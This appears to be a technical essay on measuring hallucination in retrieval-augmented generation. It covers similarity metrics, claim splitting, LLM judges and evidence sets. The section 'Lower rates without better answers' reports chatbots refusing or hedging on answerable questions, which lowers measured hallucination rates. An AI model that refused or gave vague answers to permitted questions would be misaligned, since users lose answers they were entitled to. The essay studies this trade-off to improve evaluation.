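A long sentence can make an error even harder to detect. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) includes a sentence of more than forty words about university grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gives a cosine similarity of 0.96, while negating one of the two versions gives 0.98.

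Encoders also handle numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 encoders on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number. The correct answer had the higher cosine similarity 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Results varied by format, and the average for four-digit integers was exactly 50%. This evidence is less direct than the BERTScore tests, because the encoder has to represent "over 15%" as well as the number in the answer.

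Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, used the simpler task of comparing physical quantities. Across 24 encoders, similarity scores correctly ranked which of two quantities was closer to a third about 68% of the time, with chance again at 50%. The two encoders they examined most closely scored "2.5 meters" as more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because "2.5" and "7.5" look alike. The same encoders did poorly at matching digits with number words, so an answer with "8 years" may score lower against a reference with "eight years".

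These failures matter most when software uses a score to make a decision. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a system meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. The system flagged rewrites with a cosine similarity below 0.60. It caught none of 56 changes that broke the meaning, all of which scored between 0.832 and 0.9997. One rewrite changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" in a longer sentence about patients with chest tightness, and it scored 0.9608.

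Frias also tested an answer grader from LlamaIndex, a software library for building RAG systems. By default, the grader accepts an answer if its cosine with the reference is at least 0.8. Depending on the encoder, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers in his test. In the idealised calculation above, a correct answer falls below 0.8 once its new content is more than three quarters the size of the reference. The same cut-off can therefore reject a correct answer for adding content and accept an answer that reverses the reference's meaning.

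Frias's results suggest that encoders partly represent negation, but that differences in wording usually outweigh it in similarity scores. He points out that people usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two, but replace most of the words when they restate it faithfully. In his examples, reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, and faithful rewrites shared about 6%. When he compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words, the two best encoders scored the paraphrase higher in roughly 79% to 90% of comparisons. The test was small, with ten pairs of each type per task.

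Comparing the answer with the documents instead of the reference doesn't fix this. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) measured the cosine similarity between answers and their source documents on HaluEval, a dataset that pairs correct answers with hallucinated ones generated by ChatGPT. With the cut-off set to catch about 95% of the hallucinated answers, the method also flagged every correct one. A combined score that included the cosine completely separated the correct answers from answers taken from other questions. Similarity can therefore help detect answers about the wrong subject, but it misses most errors in answers about the right subject.

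### Baselines, encoders and long texts

In theory BERTScore runs from −1 to 1, but in practice it uses a small part of that range, especially with RoBERTa, the model that the software uses for English by default. To make scores easier to read, Zhang and colleagues introduced an optional rescaling. They paired random sentences a million times, took the average score s₀ as a baseline, and computed

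rescaled score = (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

PyPI's *BERTScore* page gives an example with a raw F1 of 0.959 and a rescaled F1 of 0.759. This implies a baseline of about 0.83, which is the average raw score for unrelated English sentences. Rescaling therefore turns a raw difference of 0.01 into about 0.06. In the invented bridge calculation, the F1 scores of 0.99 and 0.95 would become roughly 0.94 and 0.69. The answers stay in the same order because the rescaling is linear, but readers can't interpret a published BERTScore of 0.76 unless the paper states whether it is raw or rescaled.

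Scores from different encoders are not comparable either. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) gives cosines of 0.82, 0.56 and 0.97 from three encoders for "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes". The 0.97 came from a medical encoder, which the researchers chose for their study because it handled medical terms best overall. Newer or larger encoders are not reliably better at this sort of distinction. Opitz and Michail found no clear benefit from size, and the largest of the three Qwen3 encoders they tested scored lowest.

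BERTScore also depends on which layer of the network supplies the vectors, whether idf weighting is on, and the software version. The software prints a code that records these settings, and its developers ask researchers to publish that code.

With BERT and RoBERTa, BERTScore cuts off each text after 510 tokens, so any later fact in a long answer, whether supported or invented, has no effect on the score. The cut-off also means that additions, which usually leave recall almost unchanged, can lower it. If a system with retrieval puts new material first, it may push content that matches the reference past the cut-off, where it no longer counts towards recall. Encoders for whole texts have length limits too, and an evaluator should check them before scoring reports of several pages.

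### When a difference of 0.01 means something

A difference of 0.01 in a single answer's score means very little. Inserting "very well" into the sentence about grants lowered the cosine by 0.04, and changing 3.56% to 4% lowered BERTScore by almost as much. A difference of 0.01 also corresponds to different amounts of new content at different points on the scale. In the idealised cosine calculation, an addition with *b* = 0.14 lowers the score from 1.00 to 0.99, but *b* only has to grow from 0.75 to 0.78 to lower it from 0.80 to 0.79.

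Averaging over many answers can distinguish a small difference between two systems from chance, if both systems answered the same questions and the evaluator used the same settings for both. Suppose the difference between their scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 100 questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.05/√100 = 0.005, so an average difference of 0.01 is two standard errors and probably not chance. With 1,000 questions, it is more than six standard errors. Rescaling the scores doesn't make the difference any more certain, because it multiplies the difference and its standard error by the same factor.

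Small differences in BERTScore can separate systems that also differ on other measures. Zhang and colleagues list English-to-French translation systems whose raw BERTScore recall ranges only from 0.8810 to 0.8873, while their BLEU scores range from 0.408 to 0.432, a gap translation researchers would normally take seriously.

If the average BERTScore F1 falls by 0.01 after a developer adds retrieval, the developer can use precision and recall to help find the cause, as with ROUGE. If both start at 0.90, F1 falls by about 0.01 when precision drops to 0.88 and recall stays the same, but also when both drop to 0.89. Only the first pattern fits answers that gained content without losing any.

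## How a hallucination rate is calculated

A drop in BERTScore precision may mean that the answer has gained content, but an evaluator must check whether the documents support that content. To calculate a hallucination rate, the evaluator splits the answer into claims, compares each claim with the evidence set and counts the unsupported ones. The evaluator must use the same evidence set for every system in a comparison. For the bridge answers, that set is again the source document plus the retrieved passage.

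### Splitting, labelling and counting

The evidence *entails* a claim if anyone who accepts the evidence must also accept the claim. A claim that the evidence doesn't entail is either *contradicted* or *not mentioned*. Many papers call the latter "neutral".

| Answer | Claims and labels | Unsupported claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | opened in 1923: contradicted | 1 of 1 |
| B | opened in 1932: entailed; construction took eight years: entailed | 0 of 2 |
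| C | opened in 1932: entailed; construction took three years: contradicted | 1 of 2 |

Unlike the similarity scores with a single reference, this count separates B from C.

Splitting the same answer into claims more finely can change its rate. Answer C could also yield three claims (the bridge opened, the opening was in 1932, construction took three years), which would lower its rate from 1/2 to 1/3. Each claim also has to make sense on its own, because nobody can check "It took three years" without knowing what "it" was. If the splitter skips a claim, nobody checks it.

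Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, automated the procedure with two prompts to a language model. The first supplies the question and the answer and asks for one or more statements from each sentence. The second supplies the retrieved passages and the statements, and asks for a brief explanation and a yes or no for each: does the context support it? If S is the set of statements and V the set that received a yes, then

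faithfulness = |V| / |S|

The claim-level hallucination rate is one minus this score. Answer C gets 0.5. A yes-or-no verdict is the same for a contradicted claim and one that the passages don't mention, so a developer can't tell from the score which of the two is the problem.

Es and colleagues tested the score on 50 questions about recent events. ChatGPT answered each question twice, once with the relevant Wikipedia text and once without it, and people chose the more faithful answer. Ragas scores matched their choices 95% of the time, compared with 72% when the model was asked to grade faithfulness from 0 to 10, so splitting the answer first helped a lot. But the test was easy because the events were too recent for the model to have learned about them in training. It doesn't show that Ragas could reliably distinguish a hallucination rate of 2% from one of 4%.

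Ragas' current documentation, *Faithfulness*, keeps the same formula. Ragas also offers a version in which a small trained classifier, HHEM-2.1-Open, replaces the large language model in checking the claims. Both versions appear in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*.

Evaluators can count sentences or whole answers instead of claims. Suppose answer C continued with "It is a steel arch", and the passage confirmed this. One of its three claims would be unsupported, so the hallucination rate would be 1/3 by claim, 1/2 by sentence and 1/1 by answer. An evaluator could also mark the exact words that are wrong, called a *span*. In this answer, the evaluator would mark one span ("three") in fifteen words.

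RAGTruth, by Niu and colleagues, was an early large collection of span labels for RAG. In one example, the passage gives weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy as the recommended time for a 3D ultrasound and weeks 24 to 30 as the time for the best pictures. The model wrote "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", and the annotators marked those words as a conflict. Span labels show developers exactly where an answer is wrong. But the correct text isn't divided into spans, so there is no total number of spans to divide by, and Niu and colleagues instead counted hallucinated spans per hundred words.

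RAGTruth reports at least one hallucinated span in 43.1% of responses. The rate ranged from 29.1% in question answering to 68.6% when models had to turn structured business data into prose. The models rank differently depending on whether responses or spans are counted. Mistral-7B had the most responses with a hallucination (1,953, against 1,677 for Llama-2-13B), but Llama-2-13B had more hallucinated spans (3,799 against 3,562). In the business-data task, GPT-4 produced fewer hallucinated spans than GPT-3.5 but more per hundred words, because its responses were shorter.

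### People, trained models and LLM judges

Human labels are the usual standard, but they are expensive and imperfect. Two annotators read each RAGTruth response, with a third review when they differed considerably. They agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of spans, since it is easier to agree that something is wrong than on which words are wrong. Chen and colleagues worked with much longer documents and trained 18 annotators to label sentences. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was correct about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were correct 89% of the time, so the researchers collected up to six votes per sample. Each answer then received the strictest label given to any of its sentences, so one sentence labeled "not mentioned" made the whole answer unfaithful.

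Automatic checkers are mostly of two types. A trained model, such as an entailment classifier, learns from labelled pairs of evidence and text, and is usually small and cheap to run. An LLM judge gets its instructions in a prompt and needs no labelled examples. Their errors affect the rate in a predictable way. Suppose that a checker flags answers as hallucinated with precision P and recall R. The number of correct flags is P times the flagged answers, and also R times the truly hallucinated ones, so

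reported rate / true rate = R / P

On RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo, prompted as a judge, had a precision of 46.9% and a recall of 97.9%, so its judgments would have given a hallucination rate about 2.1 times the true one. A small Llama-2 model that they had trained on RAGTruth's own labels had a precision of 76.9% and a recall of 80.7%, which would have given about 1.05 times the true rate. A ratio near 1 means only that false alarms and misses nearly cancel out in the total, and the trained model still missed about a fifth of the hallucinated responses.

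Judges have improved since then. Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 3.5 as a judge, and on their own dataset it reached an F1 of 0.694, slightly ahead of a model trained on that dataset (0.663). Both scored above 0.7 on shorter documents, but on documents longer than 5,000 characters the judge fell to 0.621 and the trained model to 0.504. Claude Sonnet 3.5 is now an old model, so a current judge would probably score higher.

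Contradictions seem to be harder to label than support. In *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) compared a legal expert's labels with those of RefChecker, a program that uses a language model (here GPT-4) to extract short claims and give each one of the three labels. The expert found only 7 contradicted claims among 453 about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. RefChecker caught one of them, and its precision of 2.6% implies nearly forty false alarms. It did far better on entailed claims (F1 of 78.6%) and neutral ones (70.1%), but it still overcounted unsupported claims. Its precision and recall on entailed claims imply that it labelled about 43% of all claims as unsupported, compared with the expert's 35%.

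Splitting answers into claims appeared easier than labelling the claims. The researchers report that about 98% of the extracted claims were valid, but this figure covers 851 claims. In their full dataset, 838 of 968 claims (87%) were valid. Neither percentage includes claims that the program failed to extract.

### From claims to answers

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026) reports both claim-level and answer-level hallucination rates for eight legal RAG systems. The systems answered 149 questions about the GDPR and 168 about a national civil code in French. One system combined BM25, a keyword search method, with GPT-5. On the GDPR questions, 1.5% of its claims were hallucinated, the lowest share of any system, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one hallucinated claim.

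The study describes a hallucinated claim as neutral or contradicted. The benchmark paper by Das and colleagues, which reports the same percentages, defines it more exactly as a claim that neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage entails. If only the retrieved passages counted as evidence, the rate would be between 3.1% and 9.1%. A more precise figure isn't possible because the published shares for this system add up to 94% instead of 100%. If only the reference answer counted, the rate would be 50.4%, because 48.9% of the system's claims were supported additions.

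The study by Das and colleagues also lists how many hallucinated claims each answer had. For BM25 with GPT-5, 119 answers had none, 15 had one, 11 had two, 3 had three and 1 had five. Therefore, 30 of the 149 answers (20.1%) had at least one hallucinated claim, and there were 51 such claims in total. The system averaged 17.9 claims per answer, or about 2,670 in total, so the pooled claim rate is 51/2,670 = 1.9%. The published rate of 1.5% is slightly lower, probably because it averages the rates of individual answers, which gives a short answer as much weight as a long one.

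It is tempting to calculate the answer rate directly from the claim rate. If each of *n* claims in an answer has the same probability *p* of being unsupported, and the claims are independent, then

answer rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.019 and n = 17.9, the formula gives 29%, well above the actual 20.1%. The table compares its predictions with the results for three of the systems, using pooled claim rates calculated from the published counts. E5 is a search method based on embeddings.

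| System and questions | Claims per answer | Unsupported claims | Affected answers, if independent | Affected answers, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 with GPT-5, GDPR | 17.9 | 1.9% | 29% | 20.1% |
| E5 with GPT-4, GDPR | 6.9 | 3.2% | 20% | 20.1% |
| BM25 with Llama3-8B, civil code | 6.1 | 15.0% | 63% | 45.8% |

The formula works for the second system and overestimates for the other two, mainly because unsupported claims cluster in the same answers. If the search fails, the model may have no evidence for anything it writes. If it accepts a false premise, later claims build on the mistake. For example, one of the GDPR questions asks how the law requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, so a model that accepts the premise can get every detail of its answer wrong. Differences in answer length also contribute, but a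 rough allowance for them lowers the first prediction only from 29% to about 27%.

Some questions are also much harder than others. With BM25 and Llama3-8B, 26.2% of the answers to civil-code questions written from a legal expert's point of view had a hallucination, compared with 80% for questions written from an ordinary citizen's. When errors concentrate in certain answers like this, they affect fewer answers than the average claim rate would suggest. The formula is still a useful rough guide. The number of unsupported claims also sets an upper limit, since 51 unsupported claims can affect at most 51 of 149 answers, or 34%.

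Systems with very different claim rates can have the same answer rate because their answers differ in length. In the table, E5 with GPT-4 had a higher claim rate than BM25 with GPT-5 but hallucinated in exactly as many GDPR answers, because it made far fewer claims per answer. Das and colleagues also tested BM25 with GPT-5 on 71 new GDPR questions written by a legal expert. Its published claim rate rose from 1.5% to 7.2%, but its answer rate rose only from 20.1% to 22.5%, because it made 5.2 claims per answer instead of 17.9.

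This matters when comparing a system with and without retrieval, because retrieval often makes answers longer. Suppose a model without retrieval makes 4 claims per answer and 4% are unsupported. With retrieval, it makes 15 claims per answer and 2% are unsupported. Under the independence formula, the share of affected answers rises from 15% to 26% even though the share of unsupported claims has halved. A lawyer who will rely on the whole answer has reason to care more about the share of affected answers, while a developer who wants to know whether the model sticks to its passages has reason to care more about the share of unsupported claims.

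Das and colleagues also report "strict" rates, which count only contradicted claims. These rates are hard to use because they can exceed the ordinary rates, even though contradicted claims should be a subset of unsupported ones. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code, the strict claim rate is 6.1% and the ordinary rate is 1.2%. The two rates probably come from different comparisons. Contradictions are also detected poorly, which makes the strict rates less reliable.

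### Lower rates without better answers

A refusal contains no claims about the subject, so it can't contain an unsupported one. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and 20 of the answers contain a hallucination. If it instead refuses half of the questions at random, about 10 hallucinated answers remain. The rate per question falls to about 10%, while the rate per answer given stays at about 20%. Under Ragas-style faithfulness, a refusal without any claims scores 0/0, and an evaluator who sets this to 1 gives every such refusal full marks.

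Refusals had a large effect on the results of Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*. They put 62 cancer questions in Japanese to six chatbots. Two retrieved from the Cancer Information Service (CIS), a reviewed website of Japan's National Cancer Center, two used Google results, and two had no retrieval. The instructions told the models to say so if they didn't know the answer. In this study "hallucination" meant false or potentially harmful medical information, as judged by the researchers, and not a claim that the retrieved text fails to support. The last two columns below come from their counts:

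| Chatbot | Questions answered | Answers with hallucinations | Rate per question | Rate per answer given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, no retrieval | 62 | 25 | 40% | 40% |
| GPT-4, no retrieval | 62 | 23 | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5, Google | 50 | 14 | 23% | 28% |
| GPT-4, Google | 30 | 8 | 13% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5, CIS | 30 | 2 | 3% | 7% |
| GPT-4, CIS | 22 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With Google results, GPT-4 seems much less prone to hallucination than GPT-3.5 when the rate is calculated per question. That difference is mostly because GPT-4 answered fewer questions, and the two models' rates are almost the same when calculated per answer given.

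GPT-4 with the CIS pages had no hallucinations, but it left 40 of the 62 questions unanswered. For 31 of them this was the right response, because the website didn't cover the subject. The website did cover the other 9, so the chatbot failed to answer 29% of the 31 covered questions. Twenty-two answers are also too few to establish a rate of zero. With a true rate of around 13%, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no hallucinations in 22 answers. Retrieval from a good source still clearly helped. GPT-3.5 with the CIS pages answered 30 of the 31 covered questions, and only 2 of its answers contained a hallucination.

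Instructions can make a model more likely to refuse to answer, even when the text contains the answer. For *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted invented facts into very long texts based on Balzac's novels. They asked four models about these facts and about things the text did not mention. "Faithfulness" was the share of cases in which a model avoided making something up. Half of the tests added an instruction that told the model not to guess and to reply "not mentioned" where appropriate.

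For ChatGPT-5-mini, this instruction raised faithfulness from 74.1% to 89.8%, but the share of explicitly stated facts that it found fell from 96.4% to 90.3%. With the longest texts the model could take, faithfulness rose from 73% to 90% and the share of facts found fell from 89% to 72%. In some tests at this length, the researchers clustered the facts around the middle of the text, and ChatGPT-5-mini scored 100% for faithfulness without finding any of them. Each of those tests had only ten questions of each type, but Ebrahimzadeh and Salili point out that a model that refuses every question gets 100%, which is true for any sample size.

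The trade-off varies from model to model. With the same instruction, Deepseek-v3.2 gained 4.5 points of faithfulness and lost less than one point on stated facts. Roig (2025, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*) likewise found that locating facts and declining to invent them are separate abilities. He generated business documents from a database of known facts so he could ask about people and companies that did not appear in them. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-30B both correctly declined 54.5% of these questions. But when the answer was in one of the documents, Qwen3-30B answered 82.3% of questions correctly and Llama-3.2-1B only 4.5%. GLM-4.5 did well on both kinds of question, with 100% and 93.6% respectively.

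A filter that removes suspicious answers can lower the hallucination rate the same way refusals do, by leaving some requests unanswered. Niu and colleagues took responses from two weak models to 450 requests and used their trained detector to choose between them. Choosing at random gave a hallucination rate of 52.4%. Choosing the response with fewer detected hallucination spans lowered it to 41.1%. Accepting only responses with no detected spans lowered it to 19.3%, but left 122 of the 450 requests without an acceptable response. An evaluator can show how much of an improvement comes from unanswered questions by reporting both the hallucination rate per answer given and the share of answerable questions that each system answered.

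Giving a shorter answer is a milder form of refusal. If answer C had stopped after "The bridge opened in 1932", its rate would have been zero. Stopping answer B at the same point would have left its rate at zero but removed a correct and useful fact. Niu and colleagues found that longer responses generally contained more hallucinated spans, and that in question answering and summarisation these spans tended to come near the end. Cutting answers short should therefore lower the answer rate, even if the model has not otherwise improved.

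Padding an answer with supported claims lowers its claim-level hallucination rate. If one of an answer's five claims is unsupported, the rate is 20%. Adding fifteen statements copied from the retrieved passages lowers it to 5%. The answer-level rate doesn't fall, since the answer still contains an unsupported claim. An evaluator who reports both rates, with the average number of claims per answer, will notice the padding.

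Vague wording is harder to catch because it doesn't change the number of claims. "The bridge took several years to build" and "The bridge took eight years to build" are each one claim, and the retrieved passage entails both. A model that always chose the first wording would make fewer mistakes but tell its readers less. Nishisako and colleagues put such replies, 35 of the 372 responses, into a separate category called "unclear". One question asked which hospital in a particular ward of Sapporo would be best for a friend with bile duct cancer. The chatbots without retrieval named three hospitals, one of which does not exist, and the researchers counted this as a hallucination. GPT-3.5 with Google results replied that Sapporo had hospitals and clinics specialising in the disease, which avoided a hallucination but didn't tell the person where to go.

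## Which documents count as evidence

An answer's hallucination rate depends on which documents the evaluator checks it against. In answer B ("The bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of construction"), the construction time comes from the retrieved passage, while the source document and the reference answer give only the year.

| Evidence set | Unsupported claims in answer B | Question that the rate answers |
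| --- | --- | --- |
| Source document alone | 1 of 2 | Does the answer keep to the document the task is about? |
| Source document and retrieved passages | 0 of 2 | Does the answer keep to the text in the model's input? |
| Reference answer alone | 1 of 2 | Does the answer keep to what the reference writer included? |
| The world | 0 of 2, if construction really took eight years | Is the answer true? |

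The source document alone is the right choice of evidence when readers will assume that everything in the answer comes from it. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract doesn't want clauses from other contracts, however accurate. The source document is not enough when the task calls for outside material. *PlainQAFact* (2025) deals with plain-language summaries of biomedical abstracts, whose writers add explanations for lay readers. Human annotators classified 44% of the sentences in its benchmark as such explanations. The abstract alone would not support many of them, so the paper's metric also checks them against retrieved medical knowledge.

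Checking a retrieval system's answers against the reference answer alone is rarely suitable, because any detail missing from the reference counts as a hallucination, even if the retrieved documents support it. The GDPR tests by Das and colleagues showed this problem.

Users mostly care whether an answer is true, but an evaluator still has to choose which sources to check it against. Adlakha and colleagues judged correctness only for the part of an answer that addressed the question. A model asked for the capital of Canada might also give Ottawa's population. They considered such extras too hard to verify in general, so they checked only whether the passage supported them. Liu and colleagues recommend using a limited source with a fixed version, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines.

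### Comparing a system with and without retrieval

The choice is harder when an evaluator wants to know whether retrieval has reduced hallucination, because the baseline, the system without retrieval, had less text in its input. Suppose that both systems write answer B word for word, one from the retrieved passage and the other from what it learned in training:

| Evidence set | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
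| --- | --- | --- |
| Each system's own input | 1 of 2 unsupported | 0 of 2 |
| Source document for both | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Source document and retrieved passages for both | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Judging each system against its own input shows whether each model keeps to the text it was given, and it matches what a reader with the same text could verify. But the two rates then come from different tests. In the first row, retrieval cuts the rate from 50% to 0% without changing the answer, so the drop can't show that the answer got better. The same thing can happen when a developer increases the number of retrieved passages from five to fifty.

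Using the source document as evidence for both systems removes this problem, since both systems had that document. It also takes little work, because the evidence stays the same when the developer tries another retriever. But if retrieval works as intended and the model uses the passages, the model's measured hallucination rate goes up. Without the passages as evidence, the evaluator can't tell whether the increase comes from additions the passages support or from invented ones.

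When the source document and the retrieved passages count as evidence for both systems, identical answers get identical rates, and B scores better than C. However, the baseline never saw the passages. If its "eight years" happens to match one of them, the claim is probably true, but the model didn't base it on that evidence. The baseline's rate therefore doesn't measure faithfulness to its input. For someone deciding whether to add retrieval, though, agreement with good documents is closer to what matters.

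A more serious problem is that the retriever chose the passages, so they cover the facts that a system with retrieval is likely to mention, but perhaps not those that the baseline mentions. If the baseline wrote "The bridge opened in 1932 and has a steel arch", both claims could be true, but the steel arch would count as unsupported if no passage described the bridge's structure. The combined evidence set therefore tends to favour the system with retrieval.

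An evaluator can reduce this bias by searching the whole document collection for evidence on every claim from either system. Liu and colleagues' framework supports this approach. It requires an evaluator to specify what counts as true (the reference world), how much of it the model can access (the view), and which source takes precedence when two conflict (the conflict policy). In their RAG example, the reference world is the whole collection plus general world knowledge, and the retrieved documents are only the view. The evaluator therefore judges both systems by the same standard of truth, even though retrieval changes what the model can access. The extra searches cost money and will sometimes miss evidence.

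The combined set, extended by such searches where possible, seems best for deciding whether retrieval improved the answers. For the system with retrieval, a hallucination rate measured against its own input is still useful because it shows whether the model keeps to the passages it was given, but that rate shouldn't be compared with the baseline's.

The problem disappears if every system receives the same passages. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compares language models this way. Each model answered 2,989 questions about maternal and newborn care using the same highly relevant guideline passages, so any difference in faithfulness came from the model or the prompt. This helps a developer choose a model, but it doesn't measure how much retrieval contributes. The scores are also an upper limit, because a live search sometimes returns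 the wrong passages.

### Why a system without documents can look faithful

When the baseline has no documents in its input, its score depends on how the metric treats claims that the evidence doesn't mention. Ragas counts a claim as faithful only if the retrieved text supports it. The default rule in DeepEval's documentation is weaker: a claim passes if it doesn't contradict the retrieved text. (DeepEval is another software package for evaluating language models.)

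These rules respond to extra evidence in opposite ways. Let F(E) be the faithfulness of a fixed answer against an evidence set E, and let E′ be the same set with more documents added. If the labels are correct and the documents agree with one another, then

Support rule: F(E) ≤ F(E′)

Contradiction rule: F(E) ≥ F(E′)

Adding documents can cause more claims to be supported or contradicted, but it can't remove support or contradiction that a claim already has. With no documents, any answer that makes a factual claim scores 0 under the support rule and 1 under the contradiction rule. If an evaluator judges each system against its own input, the support rule therefore favours retrieval and the contradiction rule favours the baseline.

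Bal and Puhan (2026) obtained such a result with DeepEval in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They tested five retrieval methods and a no-retrieval condition on 250 biomedical questions, using GPT-4o-mini both to write and to judge the answers. Average faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902 with retrieval and 0.978 without it. They call the 0.978 a measurement artefact, because there was no context for the answers to contradict. DeepEval's rule, strictly applied, should have given exactly 1, so the missing 0.022 is probably judge error. Under the Ragas rule, the same answers would have scored close to 0, apart from any refusals.

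Answers without retrieval scored 0.287 for relevance to the question, compared with 0.658 to 0.701 for answers with retrieval. Bal and Puhan describe the answers without retrieval as generic biomedical text. Refusals may also have lowered their score, since the prompt told the model to report insufficient evidence when the documents didn't contain the answer.

The artefact also inflates averages. Bal and Puhan combine four scores into one, which is 0.316 for the condition without retrieval. Faithfulness accounts for 77% of that combined score because two of the other three scores are zero.

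The two rules can disagree even when the model has a document. If the only evidence about the bridge is the source document, which doesn't mention construction, answers B and C both score 1.0 under DeepEval's default rule and 0.5 under the Ragas rule. DeepEval has a setting that stops ambiguous claims from counting as faithful, but it is off by default. Its documentation page is also inconsistent, because one of the FAQ answers says that a true claim missing from the retrieved text counts as unfaithful. An evaluator who reports "faithfulness" should therefore name the software, version and settings.

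### A baseline that could only score zero

In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) report a measure with the opposite bias. They asked five models 50 questions based on the German guideline for oral cavity cancer, with and without passages from the guideline. "Citation groundedness", which depends on whether the models cite places in the retrieved text, rose from 0% to between 51% and 89%. But a model without retrieved text has no such places to cite, so its score is zero by construction, as Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge.

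They still treat groundedness as their primary evidence because a program computes it from the search logs without human or AI judgment. But it can't show how much retrieval improved the answers, since a system without retrieval can only score zero. It is more useful for comparing systems that all have retrieval. For example, GPT-5 scored 89% on groundedness and Qwen3-Next-80B scored 51%, although both had a hallucination rate of 4%.

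Those hallucination rates come from a separate test that used the same evidence in both conditions. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with a gold answer taken from the guideline. It flagged answers that contradicted the gold answer or established knowledge, or that made up specific details, whether or not they had citations. Under this definition, a supported addition is not a hallucination.

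| Model | Flagged without retrieval | Flagged with retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% |
| All five | 42% | 4% |

This is much better evidence that retrieval helped. The rate also fell from 32% to 1% on 25 further questions about the same guideline, and from 40% to 4% on 20 questions about another one. Answers with retrieval averaged 264 words, compared with 484 without it, which gave them less room for error. The reduction remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

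The size of the drop is less certain. The gold answers come from the same guideline that the system searched, so the test favours retrieval wherever the guideline differs from other respectable sources. The prompt also included an instruction to give official recommendation grades where possible, and a model without the guideline has to recall or guess them.

An earlier round with three expert reviewers gave very different rates. They flagged between 1.3% and 10% of the answers from the four models other than GPT-5, which all answered without retrieval. A GPT-5 chatbot with access to the guideline had a rate of 7.3%, higher than three of those four. Vollmer and colleagues treat the judge's rates as replacing these. In a later round, the experts' overall rate (16.5%) was close to the judge's (18.2%). But the experts could tell 98.5% of the time whether a model had used the guideline, even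 with the citations removed, so their expectations may have influenced their ratings.

### Faithful answers that are false

If a retrieved document is wrong, a faithful model will repeat the error. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post that ranked him first in an invented hot-dog-eating championship for technology journalists. A day later, Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results, put him first among hot-dog-eating journalists and cited his win. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times article, reports this along with Google's reply that most examples of this kind involve unrealistic searches. The claim that he won would count as supported if it were checked against the blog post.

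A document can also be genuine but out of date. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, describes an answer that cites *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that no court has overturned. But the answer relies on its description of an older case, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which has been overturned. An evaluator who saw only the retrieved decision could easily mark the answer as supported.

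*Hallucination-Free?* avoids this mistake by using the law in force as its standard. It counts a response as hallucinated if it is factually wrong or cites a source that doesn't support it. A correct response without citations is only "incomplete". This definition also suits comparison with a baseline that has no retrieval, because the baseline's responses aren't counted as hallucinated merely for citing nothing.

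The evidence sometimes contains contradictions. Google's AI Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in 1986. One of the linked pages, a Wikipedia article, gave both years. If support anywhere in the evidence is enough, the false answer "1987" counts as faithful. If any contradiction makes a claim unfaithful, both "1987" and the correct answer, "1986", fail. An answer that reported the disagreement would pass under either rule. Evaluators have to decide how to handle such cases before labelling starts, and Liu and colleagues ask for a conflict policy for this purpose.

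Some systems try to resolve conflicts themselves. *When Context Misleads* (2026) presents a method that chooses between the user's prompt, the retrieved text and the model's memory according to what the user wants. If such a system correctly rejects a bad passage, a faithfulness score based on that passage will go down.

### Correct answers without support

A model can also state a fact that it learned in training but that isn't in any of its documents. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) calls such a statement a faithfulness hallucination.

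Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, measured how often this happens in three commercial RAG systems, one of them sold by their own employer, CustomGPT.ai. They collected one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer. A system that keeps to its documents should decline these questions, so the researchers counted every answer as a violation, even a correct one. They asked each question three times, which gave 54 trials per system:

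| System | Questions answered, of 54 | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 53 | 33 |
| OpenAI | 12 | 6 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 | 6 |

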